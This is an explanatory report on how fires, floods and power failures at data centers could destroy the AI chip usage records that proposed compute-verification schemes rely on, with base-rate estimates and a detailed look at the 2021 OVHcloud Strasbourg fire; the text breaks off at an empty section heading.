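# Data-center disasters and the loss of AI chip usage records

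## What are AI chip usage records, and why would a disaster matter to a verifier?

An AI chip usage record is a log of what an AI chip in a data center did and when. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are accelerators built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed that whoever runs a large data center (the operator) should keep these records so that an inspectorate, regulator or treaty body (the verifier) can confirm that nobody has trained a forbidden model there.

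The records are stored on physical equipment, which is vulnerable to fire, flood and power failure. Mass log loss is the disappearance of many accelerators' usage records in a single event. The most severe cause is a total loss, an event that destroys a whole building or data hall, as the March 2021 fire did at the French hosting company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg. An honest operator that loses its records this way can no longer prove that it followed the rules, while a dishonest one may benefit from the loss or may cause it with a staged disaster. A staged disaster is a fire, flood or power failure caused on purpose to destroy records or to explain their absence.

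### Why verifiers want to know what accelerators did

Training a large model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that this requires hundreds or thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months. A rule on AI development can therefore limit the number of operations in a training run, or attach duties to runs above a certain number. For example, the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

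A forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside. As Shavit notes, both use the same hardware, and they differ at most in code and data. A verifier can count the accelerators in a building to establish how much training an operator could do, but needs some record of the work to find out what the operator did. The verifier also cannot assume that a violator would avoid monitored data centers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes violators who do their research on small secret clusters and then train on large monitored ones, because that is where they can find enough computing power.

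A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, would do 4×10^18 a second in all. It could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about 22 hours, and it would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days. A month without records would therefore be long enough for a training run of that size.

### How the records would work

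In the 2023 scheme, the accelerators do the logging. At random moments the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, briefly halts an accelerator and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The copy goes to the host server and then to the operator's long-term storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that reveals whether the copy is later changed. The firmware either keeps the hash in permanent memory on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The operator also stores a transcript of every training run, consisting of the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick accelerators at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript behind each one. Shavit left it to future research to find a reliable way of checking that a transcript is genuine.

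Inspectors need to examine only a few accelerators because a large run leaves traces on so many. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 accelerators in the example cluster spend 30 days on forbidden training, and that each saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, the rate in Shavit's examples. About 95 percent of the 1,000 will then hold at least one trace. If every such trace is incriminating, an inspector who checks 24 accelerators chosen at random from the whole cluster has a nine-in-ten chance of finding one. To escape detection by tampering, the operator would have to clean up nearly all of the 1,000 without leaving evidence of it. A fire that destroys the hall eliminates all the traces overnight. Shavit foresaw this in a footnote, but wrote only that if an operator's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition in large numbers, the verifier can open an investigation into whether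 the operator is lying.

Later proposals rely more on the full set of records. They are modeled on nuclear accounting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors regularly check the declared amounts. For AI chips, the unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that a data center keep a registry of its chips' activities, let the verifier check it, and then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

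The example cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^25 operations would use about 6.9 million of them. If the verifier can confirm 7.0 million chip-hours of declared work, the remaining 0.2 million are far too few for such a run, so the verifier can rule it out. If a disaster destroys the registry and the supporting logs, all 7.2 million become unexplained. The verifier can then no longer rule out such a run, even though the operator may have done nothing wrong.

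A registry kept by the operator could be false, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes separate ways to check it. Network taps would log a random sample of the data passing between servers. Power sensors would count the hours in which accelerators were active, and might reveal whether the pattern of power draw fits the declared work. Security features inside the chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence could provide further checks. According to the working paper, which had not been formally peer-reviewed, many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

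Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a GPU and used it to detect training hidden among declared work. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It learns what permitted work looks like from earlier recordings, and Kimpson warns that incomplete or corrupt recordings can undermine it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, applied the same idea to the power draw of a whole facility. On simulated data, their method found at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them.

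*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every line between a data center and the outside world. The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, and the operator must store the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier can then challenge the operator to produce the data behind any hash. The paper calculates that 3,200 random challenges would expose misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96 percent confidence. But an operator whose storage has burned will fail every challenge, even if it reported accurately.

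### Does anyone have to keep such records?

Published work does not describe any international agreement in force at the end of 2026 that requires these records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or for ways of verifying them. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include reporting of compute use, and four include monitoring by devices outside the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also treats AI agreements as something for the future, and suggests using export controls to test the methods.

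National law requires less than the proposals do. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom as of April 2026 and found that all three relied on compute figures reported by companies, with no independent technical means of checking them. A 2023 US executive order required reports above a compute threshold, but a new order revoked it in January 2025.

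According to Ansari, cloud companies already log chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw and network use for billing, service optimization and fraud detection. These logs could be a starting point for usage records, but each covers only one provider and leaves out accelerators that a company runs for itself.

### Where the records would sit, and what one fire can reach

The proposals leave a good deal open about storage, and the choice decides what a disaster can destroy.

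| Place | What could sit there | Fire that destroys the data hall | Power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator | Hashes of snapshots, certificates of completed work | Lost with the chip | Working memory lost, permanent memory usually intact |
| On the host server | Snapshots on their way to storage, activity logs | Lost | Data already on disk usually intact |
| In a log store on site | Full snapshots, training transcripts, tap and sensor logs | Depends on the walls and distance between store and hall | Data already on disk usually intact |
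| Off site | Hashes on the verifier's server, second copies of the records | Intact | Intact |

A flood damages whatever is below the water line much as a fire would. A power failure is normally the mildest of the three. However, one option that Baker and colleagues list is to store certificates of completed work in the memory of chips that are kept powered at all times, and an ordinary blackout would erase those certificates.

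Several sensible design choices keep the records near the accelerators. Sending sensor data to the verifier over a network could create security problems, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices' logs on site, under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. They also estimate that a single network tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, which makes copying the data to another city unattractive even after heavy sampling. These measures protect an operator's secrets and hold down its costs, but they can leave the accelerators and the evidence about them in the same building. An off-site copy, kept where the same disaster cannot reach it, avoids this. Sending hashes to the verifier in advance is of limited help because a lost record cannot be reconstructed from its hash.

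### What a claim of mass log loss leaves open

When an operator reports that a disaster has destroyed its usage records, the verifier must determine whether the disaster happened, whether it destroyed those records, and whether it was an accident.

The easiest question to settle will often be whether the disaster happened. A large fire is hard to invent, but outsiders may see little sign of a power failure inside one hall. Whether the disaster destroyed the missing records depends partly on how many of them it could have reached. If a fire reaches 2,000 of the example cluster's 10,000 accelerators and the logs stored beside them, it explains a gap in the records of those 2,000, but not why the logs of the other 8,000 are also missing. The 2,000 accelerators alone would need almost five months for a run of 10^25 operations.

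Suppose the example cluster is in one building and its log store is in another, thirty meters away. An electrical fault starts a fire that guts the accelerator hall but leaves the log store unharmed. Fire investigators correctly conclude that the cause was accidental. But the operator had carried out a forbidden training run that spring, and during the clean-up a manager has the log store's drives thrown out with the wreckage. The operator then reports that the fire destroyed everything. The fire was real and accidental, but the report is false, because the records survived the fire and the manager got rid of them afterwards.

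If the log store had instead been inside the hall and somebody had set the fire on purpose, the fire would have been a staged disaster that destroyed the records. The neighbors would have seen the same smoke in either case, and also if an honest operator had lost the records in an accidental fire.

Losing records in a disaster creates a problem for verification schemes that infer guilt from a failure to cooperate. Shavit treats an operator's refusal to comply with verification as an indication of guilt, and Baker and colleagues point to a similar presumption in nuclear non-proliferation. But an operator whose records burned in a fire has not refused to comply. A verifier that presumes guilt anyway will punish the victims of accidents, while one that accepts every real fire as an excuse will let operators hide forbidden runs by setting fires.

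## How often do fires, floods and power failures destroy many servers at once?

The less often data centers suffer disasters large enough to cause mass log loss, the more a report of such a loss should surprise a verifier. The available counts of disasters come from press reports, industry surveys and confidential reports by operators. Nobody compiled these counts for verification, and they mostly record fires and outages rather than destroyed servers, so estimating a usable rate from them takes several steps.

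### What the counts contain

The Energy Incident Register is a public website that collects accidents at power plants, grid equipment and data centers. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* covered its data-center figures in October 2026, and the Russian trade site ServerNews gave more detail. The register then held 93 data-center incidents from 2010 to 2026, in 26 countries. Of these, 52 were fires or other heat events, and 18 of those 52 were labeled "major". There were 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 by that point in 2026.

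The equipment most often involved was the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and power electronics that keep a data center running during a power cut. UPS equipment and battery rooms accounted for 22 incidents, and backup generators for 15. In 53 cases, the press reports did not identify the equipment.

The Energy Incident Register's editors write its entries from public reporting. *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut*, for example, rests on one Indian news story and is labeled "provisional," with the note "Descriptive, not investigative." First reports can get the cause wrong. Early reports of a May 2025 fire at a data center in Hillsboro, Oregon, mentioned batteries, but according to Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026), investigators later traced it to a power cabinet in a UPS room. Such an error doesn't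 change the number of fires, but it distorts any breakdown by cause.

Coverage is also uneven between countries. The register had 33 incidents for the United States and 14 for the United Kingdom. According to Fleck's *Which Countries Have The Most Data Centers?* (2026), the directory Cloudscene listed 5,427 data centers in the United States and 523 in the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom thus had more than four times as many recorded incidents per data center. The register, which prices its subscriptions in pounds, probably follows the British press more closely, since British sites are unlikely to be four times as dangerous.

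ServerNews added that the register's list of data-center incidents had since grown from 93 to 174, 50 of them from 2024 or later. That leaves 124 from before 2024, up from 46, while the number from 2024 or later rose only from 47 to 50, so the editors had evidently been filling in older years. The longer list was still incomplete, since ServerNews knew of incidents at Russian data centers that were missing from it. The register as a whole, which numbers all its energy incidents in one series, kept growing quickly. The entry on the Indian transformer, published on 21 November 2026, was number 2989. Eleven days later, Energy Incident Register's *Transformer fire forces courthouse evacuation and cuts power to more than 3,000* was number 3158.

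Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centers, receives confidential incident reports from its members. Shortly after the Strasbourg fire of 2021, it had details of 25 data-center fires, gathered over many years. Of these, 14 were on public record and 11 appeared only in the members' database. A count based on press reports would therefore miss many fires, though presumably fewer of the large ones. Uptime's analysis, which DCD republished, described most of the 25 fires as quickly isolated and extinguished.

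Pinfa's *Data centre fires a "significant threat"* (2023) cites a list by analysts at Dgtl Infra of 19 major data-center fires in the preceding decade. Pinfa represents makers of flame retardants and has an interest in the subject, but it did not compile the list. The register has only 18 major fires in about seventeen years, so either it missed some or the two lists define "major" differently.

### Is the number of fires really rising?

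Uptime's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) states that major fires have gradually become more frequent in recent years. It names lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems as a clear contributing factor and adds that the rapid construction of new sites may explain part of the increase. The register shows a sharper rise, from 8 incidents to 20.

Chance is a poor explanation for that jump. If 28 incidents fell at random into two equally dangerous years, a split at least as uneven as 8 and 20 would happen about 4 percent of the time. More thorough reporting may explain it better. On the October list, the years before 2024 averaged 3.3 incidents and the three years from 2024 about 16, nearly five times as many. After the editors filled in the older years, the averages were 8.9 and about 17, less than a twofold increase. The rise from 2024 to 2025 remains after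 these additions, because only three of them date from after 2023. But recent incidents are easier to find in the press than small older ones, which would raise the counts for 2025 and 2026 relative to 2024.

Uptime's count of publicly reported outages rose from 27 in 2016 to 165 in 2019. Donnellan and colleagues warn that these totals may not reflect the underlying number of outages, since news and social media have reported more of them over time. Uptime's surveys, which ask operators directly, suggest that outages in general have become less common. The share of operators that had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2025.

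New construction alone probably does not explain a doubling of incidents in one year, because the industry would have had to add some 12,000 sites in that year. Cloudscene listed more than 11,800 data centers in March 2024, according to Voronoi, and more than 11,700 in May 2026. The directory has probably not kept up, since its figure for China was exactly 449 on both dates, but Mitchell found in *Measuring Data Center Growth* that 136 countries had registered new data centers in another directory, PeeringDB, since July 2020. Sites have also become larger, which counts of sites do not measure, and larger sites have more batteries and switchgear that can fail.

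Lithium-ion batteries are also a physical reason to expect more serious fires. *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (Bizo, 2026) describes how a failing lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, a chemical reaction that releases heat and spreads from cell to cell. Some types of cell produce their own oxygen, so the reaction continues even without oxygen in the surrounding air. The gas systems that many data centers use against fire delay the reaction by only a few minutes. Operators have been replacing lead-acid batteries with lithium-ion ones, and some newer designs put the batteries next to the servers instead of in a separate room. A moderate increase in major fires is therefore credible, but the register does not establish that they doubled.

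### A rough base rate

The base rate of data-center fires, meaning how often they happen in general, can be measured per site-year, which is one data center operating for one year. The register covers about 17 years. If the world had 10,000 data centers throughout that period, there would be 170,000 site-years, and 18 major fires would be a rate of 1.1 per 10,000 site-years.

The figure of 10,000 sites is a round number, and the published directories list somewhat more. Cloudscene lists over 11,700. 1440's *Explore a map of data centers worldwide* gives over 12,250 for August 2026, from the directory Data Center Map. Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base* describes a database of over 13,000 facilities, including cryptocurrency mining sites. The middle total, 12,250, lowers the rate to 0.9. The choice of directory has little effect on the rate, since the highest and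 lowest totals differ by about a tenth.

Two other uncertainties matter more. There were fewer data centers in 2010 than in 2026, so using the 2026 count for every year makes fires look rarer than they were. The count of 18 major fires may also be too low, because it comes from the shorter list of 93 incidents. If the longer list of 174 has the same proportion of major fires, it contains about 34.

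| Assumption | Major fires | Site-years | Major fires per 10,000 site-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sites in every year | 18 | 170,000 | 1.1 |
| 12,250 sites in every year | 18 | 208,250 | 0.9 |
| Half of 12,250 sites in the average year | 18 | 104,125 | 1.7 |
| Half of 12,250 sites, and major fires in proportion to the longer list | 34 | 104,125 | 3.3 |
| Dgtl Infra's list, ten years, 12,250 sites | 19 | 122,500 | 1.6 |

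A reasonable estimate is one to three major fires per 10,000 site-years. At that rate, a single data center would have a 0.01 to 0.03 percent chance of a major fire in a given year and a 0.1 to 0.3 percent chance over ten years. The estimate covers fires from every cause, including any set deliberately.

Most of these sites are ordinary data centers. A verifier of AI rules would watch a much smaller group, such as the 75 large sites that Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered in August 2026. At the general rate, a group of that size would have one major fire every 40 to 150 years. Fires could well be more frequent than that, because many of the 75 are campuses with several buildings, each of which can burn. Donnellan and colleagues also note that builders put up some large AI sites quickly and with relatively low resilience, and that how often and why these sites fail is not yet well understood.

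Counts based on press reports may be especially unreliable for data centers that only train AI models, because these have few outside users to notice a failure. Uptime's public database includes only failures that noticeably affect end users. Donnellan and colleagues say it could miss a major fire during a site's commissioning, for example.

### Why a major fire is usually not a total loss

"Major" describes the severity of an incident, and a fire can be severe without reaching many servers. One example is the fire at Digital Realty's data center in Singapore on 10 September 2024. *Failure Event*, an entry in the battery-accident database of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization, describes an explosion and fire among lithium-ion batteries on the third floor. Firefighters used four water jets in addition to the building's sprinklers, sent in an unmanned robot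 to cool the batteries, and took two days to bring the fire under control. EPRI lists only minor structural damage, no injuries, and "significant disruption to servers".

"Disruption" could mean anything from a loss of power to soaked equipment. The difference matters for usage records because a server that loses power still has its drives, while a fire may destroy them. An operator could truthfully report a two-day battery fire in its building and still have all its records.

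The building's layout helps explain how a fire can burn for so long and leave most of the structure standing. According to Bizo, standard practice is to enclose battery rooms in construction that can contain a fire for two hours. A two-day fire lasts far longer than that, so the outcome also depends on the sprinklers, the fire service and the spacing of the batteries. The newer designs that place batteries beside the servers lose much of this protection, because a battery fire then starts among the equipment whose records the verifier needs.

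The May 2026 fire at NorthC's data center in Almere, the Netherlands, also appears from early reports to have done most of its harm without reaching the servers. Techzine's *Fire at Dutch data center has many unintended consequences* reports that the fire was in a compartment for technical equipment, separate from the data halls. It burned all day, and the fire service ordered NorthC to cut all power to the site. Utrecht University announced that it would close the next day. Techzine published this while the fire was still burning and cautioned that the damage might extend further than it appeared from outside.

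The size of the emergency response is an even worse guide to the damage. In January 2026, eight fire engines and about 60 firefighters went to a Global Switch data center in London's Docklands after a lead-acid battery caught fire in the basement. ServerNews reported in *В аккумуляторной лондонского дата-центра Global Switch случился пожар* that the fire reached one group of batteries and was out within two hours, reportedly thanks to one firefighter with a hand extinguisher, and that customers noticed nothing. The same data center houses what Global Switch calls Europe's largest cluster of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators, which belongs to the cloud company CoreWeave. If an operator there had claimed to have lost its records, it could have pointed to a real fire, a large emergency response and news coverage, even though no accelerator had burned.

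Fires sometimes destroy entire data centers. One building at Strasbourg burned down, and pinfa reports that a fire totally destroyed the Maxnod data center. Two other fires could also be counted. The 2025 fire in Daejeon, South Korea, permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of government data. The 2026 fire in Delhi caused damage that was largely confined to a single data hall, according to the operator's assessment cited in Business Today's *Delhi data centre fire raises fears of data loss, disrupts cloud services*. Four events in 208,250 site-years is roughly one per 50,000. This rate is a minimum because it is based on a few well-publicized cases rather than a systematic count. Even so, an operator that reports a total loss is reporting an event several times rarer than a major fire.

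### Why the failure rate of single chips does not help

Operators of large clusters replace broken accelerators all the time, but the rate of these routine failures is a poor guide to whether a mass loss is plausible, because a single event can destroy many accelerators at once. If 5 percent of the accelerators in the example cluster failed each year, independently of one another, the operator would expect 500 failures a year, give or take about 20, and one or two on a typical day. The chance that 2,000 of the 10,000 would fail on the same day, written as a decimal, has more than 5,000 zeros after the point.

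That calculation is correct for independent failures, but it isn't evidence against a fire, which hits every accelerator in the building at once. The annual chance of a major fire is small, at one to three in 10,000, but it is far greater than the chance of thousands of accelerators failing independently at the same time. If 2,000 accelerators stop working at once, the failures almost certainly have a common cause.

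A rare disaster that destroys a whole cluster barely changes the average number of accelerators lost each year. If a cluster of 10,000 accelerators loses an average of 500 a year, adding a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a fire that destroys them all raises that average to about 501. An operator could therefore measure its chips' failure rate very precisely and learn nothing about the risk of an event that would destroy its records.

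### Water and power

A river or storm surge that enters a data center can ruin everything on the lower floors, but how often this happens is an open question. Neither the register nor Uptime gives a usable rate for floods. The register's data-center figures cover fires and power failures, and floods are not among the causes that operators named in Uptime's 2025 survey.

Much of the water that threatens servers comes from inside the building. In 2023 a leak at Global Switch's site in Paris set batteries on fire and disrupted Google's cloud services. Techzine reports that Google did not manage the faulty equipment and that the site ran short of water to fight the fire. The incident would be hard to classify by cause, since it started as a leak and turned into a fire, but most customers experienced it as an outage.

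Water used to fight a battery fire can also destroy servers that the flames never reach. Bizo recommends cooling lithium-ion batteries with water for an hour or longer because gas cannot stop thermal runaway, but warns that the water can damage equipment and the building if drainage is inadequate. Suppression systems also go off by mistake, so an operator could lose equipment without a fire. Uptime found in its 2021 analysis that accidental discharges, especially of high-pressure gas, had caused more serious disruption than fires themselves.

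Power failures are far more common than fires or floods. In Uptime's 2025 survey, power problems caused 45 percent of respondents' most recent impactful outages, down from 54 percent a year earlier. But they rarely lead to the worst outcomes. Donnellan and colleagues list ten of the most severe outages of 2025, and power failures caused none of them. Software or configuration errors caused four, ransomware three, fires two and a cooling failure one.

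Servers can keep running through even the largest electrical disturbances. In July 2026 a fault on a transmission line in Ashburn, Virginia, caused data centers in the area to switch to backup power. pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports that the load on the grid fell almost at once by more than 3 GW, about what 200 clusters of the example's size would draw. A similar mass disconnection happened near Fairfax, Virginia, in July 2024. InnovationAus' *US data centre boom poses new risk to energy grid operators* reports that the grid reliability body NERC was worried enough to set up a task force a month later. In both cases the concern was the stability of the grid, and the data centers disconnected because their protective equipment worked as intended.

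Sometimes backup power also fails and the servers go down, as happened at the Volta data center in London in February 2024. *Service Issue* (2024), a public log kept by the tenant IT Communications, records that power returned, the company restored its shared storage system and all its servers came back online. The follow-up work was on the building's electrical equipment, including damaged batteries in the high-voltage switchgear. The log covers only one tenant, so others may have lost data, but this recovery is what one would expect because data already on disk usually survives a blackout.

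A power cut therefore mainly destroys data that the servers had not yet written to disk. If the example cluster saves its usage records every ten minutes, it loses at most ten minutes of records in a sudden cut. For 10,000 accelerators, that is about 1,670 chip-hours, or 0.02 percent of a 30-day month. Hiding the 29-day run of 10^25 operations would take more than 4,000 such gaps. No records are needed for the outage itself, because accelerators without power do no work.

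Power failures do sometimes damage equipment. Donnellan and colleagues mention such damage as one reason recovery from even a brief interruption can take a long time, and a drive can fail when power is lost or restored. A power fault can also start a fire, as it did in the Hillsboro cabinet. An operator that blames a power failure for a missing month of records should therefore be able to show either that many drives were physically damaged or that the records were kept only in memory that needs constant power.

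## What did the Strasbourg fire destroy, and what could investigators establish?

Few total losses have left as full a public record as the fire at OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg on 10 March 2021. The main source is *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French state bureau that investigates industrial accidents. Lawsuits revealed what happened to customers' data. No verifier was checking the work of OVHcloud, which the bureau and the courts call OVH, but the investigators had to ask what burned, how the fire started, and how much of the company's account they could confirm for themselves. A verifier of AI rules would face the same questions after a fire.

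### From the alarm to the last flames

OVH had four working buildings in Strasbourg, SBG1 to SBG4, and was completing a fifth. A guard and two technicians were on duty the night of the fire. It began on the ground floor of SBG2, in rooms that held UPS equipment and batteries.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | An alarm sounds at the guard post, and cameras record fire in two power rooms |
| 00:37 | The guard finds thick black smoke |
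| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive, see electric arcs and wait for the power to go off |
| 01:13 to 01:28 | OVH staff disable backup power, first in SBG2 and then in the other buildings |
| 01:42 | The whole first floor above ground is burning |
| 01:50 | The grid company cuts the supply from a substation |
| About 02:00 | All of SBG2 is on fire |
| 02:57 | A fireboat arrives on the Rhine side with far more water |
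| 06:45 | Firefighters have the fire under control |
| 10:02 | The fire is out |

The fire destroyed all of SBG2 and 4 of the 12 rooms in SBG1, a smaller building made of stacked shipping containers. It also damaged the area between SBG2 and SBG3. Nobody was hurt.

The number of servers that burned is less clear, and BEA-RI gives no figure. It cites public estimates that about 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point, along with nearly 18 percent of the internet addresses that OVH had in active use. These numbers overstate the destruction because they include websites and addresses on servers that had only lost power. Claims Journal's *Blaze Destroys Servers at Europe's Largest Cloud Services Firm* (2021) reported on the day of the fire that it had destroyed one building and damaged another, and that the company had shut down the other two. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed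 that data locality is not disaster separation* similarly distinguishes between equipment that burned, nearby equipment that heat, smoke or water may have damaged, and healthy equipment that went offline when the site had to be made safe.

If the example cluster had filled SBG1's 12 rooms evenly, the fire would have destroyed about 3,300 of its 10,000 accelerators and any records stored beside them. An operator that reported losing all the records would have to explain how it lost those in the other eight rooms. Smoke and water might account for part of that loss, but the verifier would want to see the drives. Knowing whether the building was still in use would not tell the verifier whether the records had survived. According to the storage trade site Blocks and Files, SBG1 was eventually written off, although two thirds of its rooms had escaped destruction.

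### Why the whole building burned

Within 15 minutes, smoke detectors had gone off on every floor of SBG2, which BEA-RI took as a sign that air, and therefore smoke, moved very freely through the building. OVH had designed SBG2 to cool its servers with outside air, through openings in the façade. The building had six levels on a steel frame, with wooden floors treated with fire retardant. None of the buildings on the site had an automatic extinguishing system.

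Firefighters could not use much water until the electricity was off, and cutting it took an hour and a half from the first order. The site had no easily accessible master switch. The backup generators started automatically when grid power failed, so OVH's staff had to disable them first, and the batteries kept supplying current for about twenty minutes after that. BEA-RI estimates that the site became electrically safe at about 02:30, when SBG2 was already burning from top to bottom. The only hydrant BEA-RI counted delivered less than 60 cubic meters of water an hour.

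SBG3 also stood next to the burning building, but it was behind a wall rated to hold back a fire for two hours and suffered far less damage than SBG1. The protection was imperfect because some fire doors stayed open during the evacuation. A log store in SBG3 would probably have survived, while one in the SBG1 rooms nearest the fire would have burned.

OVH (2022) disputed several of the bureau's points in a letter of 25 July 2022. It said there were two hydrants, about 150 meters apart, but it did not know whether the firefighters had used the second. It also argued that no rule had required it to install automatic extinguishing, and that the French industry's guide to data-center fire safety came out ten years after it had designed SBG2. OVH seems to be right about the law, since BEA-RI itself explains that French environmental-safety law does not regulate server rooms as such and that the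 labor code does not specifically require automatic extinguishing.

The dispute over the battery rooms is harder to settle. BEA-RI wrote that the rooms should have met legal standards for fire resistance. OVH replied that they did in substance, with two-hour walls and a one-hour door. But the standard also requires a two-hour ceiling, which OVH's letter does not mention, and the company's own documents list a one-hour rating for SBG2's floors. BEA-RI also doubted that anyone could tell what difference better battery rooms would have made, because the fire also started in the UPS room, which the standard does not explicitly cover.

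The rest of the letter lists what OVH had changed or was changing. OVH was installing automatic extinguishing systems at every site that lacked them, raising fire resistance from 60 to 120 minutes, and moving power rooms into separate buildings where possible. It had also added a 120-cubic-meter water tank in Strasbourg. If the company carried all this out, a similar electrical fault would be much less likely to burn down one of its buildings, and a later claim of total loss from a site with these protections would need more explanation than the one in 2021.

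### Two fires in the same minute

Neither BEA-RI nor the court in Lille that later heard customers' claims suggested that anybody had set the fire. A verifier looking for a staged disaster would still have noticed three things, all of which have ordinary explanations. Fire broke out in two separate rooms almost simultaneously, the UPS in one of them had just undergone maintenance, and the company could not supply the readings that might have shown how the UPS failed.

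The two fires began in the same minute, so they almost certainly had a common cause. The batteries in one room were connected to the UPS in the other, so a single electrical fault could have affected both rooms. The surveillance video and the fire-alarm panel's log both point to an electrical fault in the UPS and its batteries. This removes most of the suspicion that the fires were deliberate, but not all of it, because one person could also have caused both.

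The maintenance is similarly ambiguous. The UPS had repeatedly switched into bypass mode, in which current reaches the servers without going through the UPS's power electronics, and nobody had found out why. Workers serviced it in the days before the fire, and one passage in BEA-RI's report mentions work that same morning, apparently 9 March. The maintenance reports recorded nothing unusual. A UPS with a recurring fault is more likely than others to need servicing and to fail, so a recent repair would be unsurprising before an accident. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which the bureau lists among the possible explanations, but it gives people a chance to tamper with the equipment too. A verifier would therefore want to know when the bypass problem first appeared, because a fault that began months before the operator had anything to hide would be hard to reconcile with deliberate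 destruction.

Sensors on the back of the UPS recorded an odd humidity reading at about 23:15, an hour and twenty minutes before the alarm, and a sharper rise shortly after 00:30. Moisture inside electrical equipment can cause a short circuit, and a cooling system was nearby. BEA-RI could not determine whether the sensors had detected real moisture or given a false reading, and it added that the humidity data alone were not enough to establish the cause. DCD went further in its summary of the official reports, writing that water had been detected near electrical systems before the fire.

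The grid company told the bureau that it had seen nothing abnormal on its network that night. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside OVH, but it only helps to rule out a grid disturbance. The fault could still have been anywhere in OVH's own equipment.

### The missing UPS readings

BEA-RI asked OVH for the voltage, current and operating mode of the UPS units at the moment of failure, but OVH replied that it did not have this data. The bureau does not say whether OVH had never recorded the data, had lost it in the fire, or had lost it some other way. OVH does not mention the missing data in its letter either, but this means little because the letter responds to the bureau's safety lessons and recommendations, none of which concerned that data.

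A verifier would mainly need to find out why the readings are missing, and surviving equipment can help. If OVH had routinely stored such readings for the UPS units in SBG3, their absence for one unit in SBG2 would call for an explanation. If it stored them for none of its units, the gap would reflect poor monitoring, and the verifier could learn nothing about the fire from it. The bureau's chronology offers another lead, because it shows that some operating data did leave the machines that night. At about the time of the alarm, the two technicians on duty received unusual information about the operating parameters of certain equipment. BEA-RI does not identify the equipment or say whether anyone kept the messages.

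Routine building data from inside SBG2 also survived the fire, although nobody had collected it for an inquiry. The bureau had video from both power rooms, the order in which the smoke detectors went off, and temperature and humidity readings, including those from a second-floor sensor until about 01:40, when the heat exceeded what it could measure. The investigators never got into SBG2, so these records had presumably been sent to storage elsewhere while the fire was still spreading.

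Surviving records show the order in which smoke detectors went off, but this gives only a rough picture of how the fire moved. BEA-RI warned that the detectors respond to smoke, not flames, and that different types respond at different speeds.

### How far the investigators got

Two investigators from BEA-RI visited the site on 11 March, the day after the fire. They could enter SBG3 but not SBG2, whose steel structure was too badly damaged to be safe. They spoke to OVH's staff, the fire service, the grid company, the supplier of the UPS and one of the experts whom a Strasbourg court had appointed to examine the cause and the losses. They did not see the court experts' material or conclusions. The bureau could not run its own tests or insist on following the experts' tests, because the law that gave it the power to take equipment away for testing dates from August 2021, too late for this inquiry.

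Despite these limits, the bureau determined where the fire started, which equipment was involved first, how the fire spread and what slowed the firefighting. It took no position on why the UPS and the batteries failed, but gave moisture, a maintenance mistake and use of the UPS outside its normal range as examples of possible explanations.

A verifier should not read BEA-RI's report as a finding that the fire was an accident. BEA-RI investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign responsibility, and cautions that using its report for any other purpose could lead to misinterpretation. Its definition of a cause includes deliberate acts, but the published report does not review the evidence for or against one.

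The court experts were better placed to settle the question because their work included tests on equipment similar to the units that had failed. In January 2023 the court in Lille noted that the inquiry was still under way and the exact causes were unknown. As of late 2026 the experts' conclusions do not appear to be public. OVH has not settled the question either. DCD reported that the company first promised a quick report of its own, later postponed it to 2022, and then published nothing that year. DCD's *A poor argument in court won't help your recovery from disaster* reported that OVH had still not fully explained the fire more than two years after it happened. Pending lawsuits give any company a reason to keep quiet about a fire, so this silence is weak evidence of anything worse.

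The bureau's report alone took more than 14 months. In that time, an operator with a second, undamaged cluster of the example's size could have completed 15 training runs of 10^25 operations. A verifier that waited for the official cause before acting would act too late, and in this case the cause may still not have been established.

### Backups in the burned building

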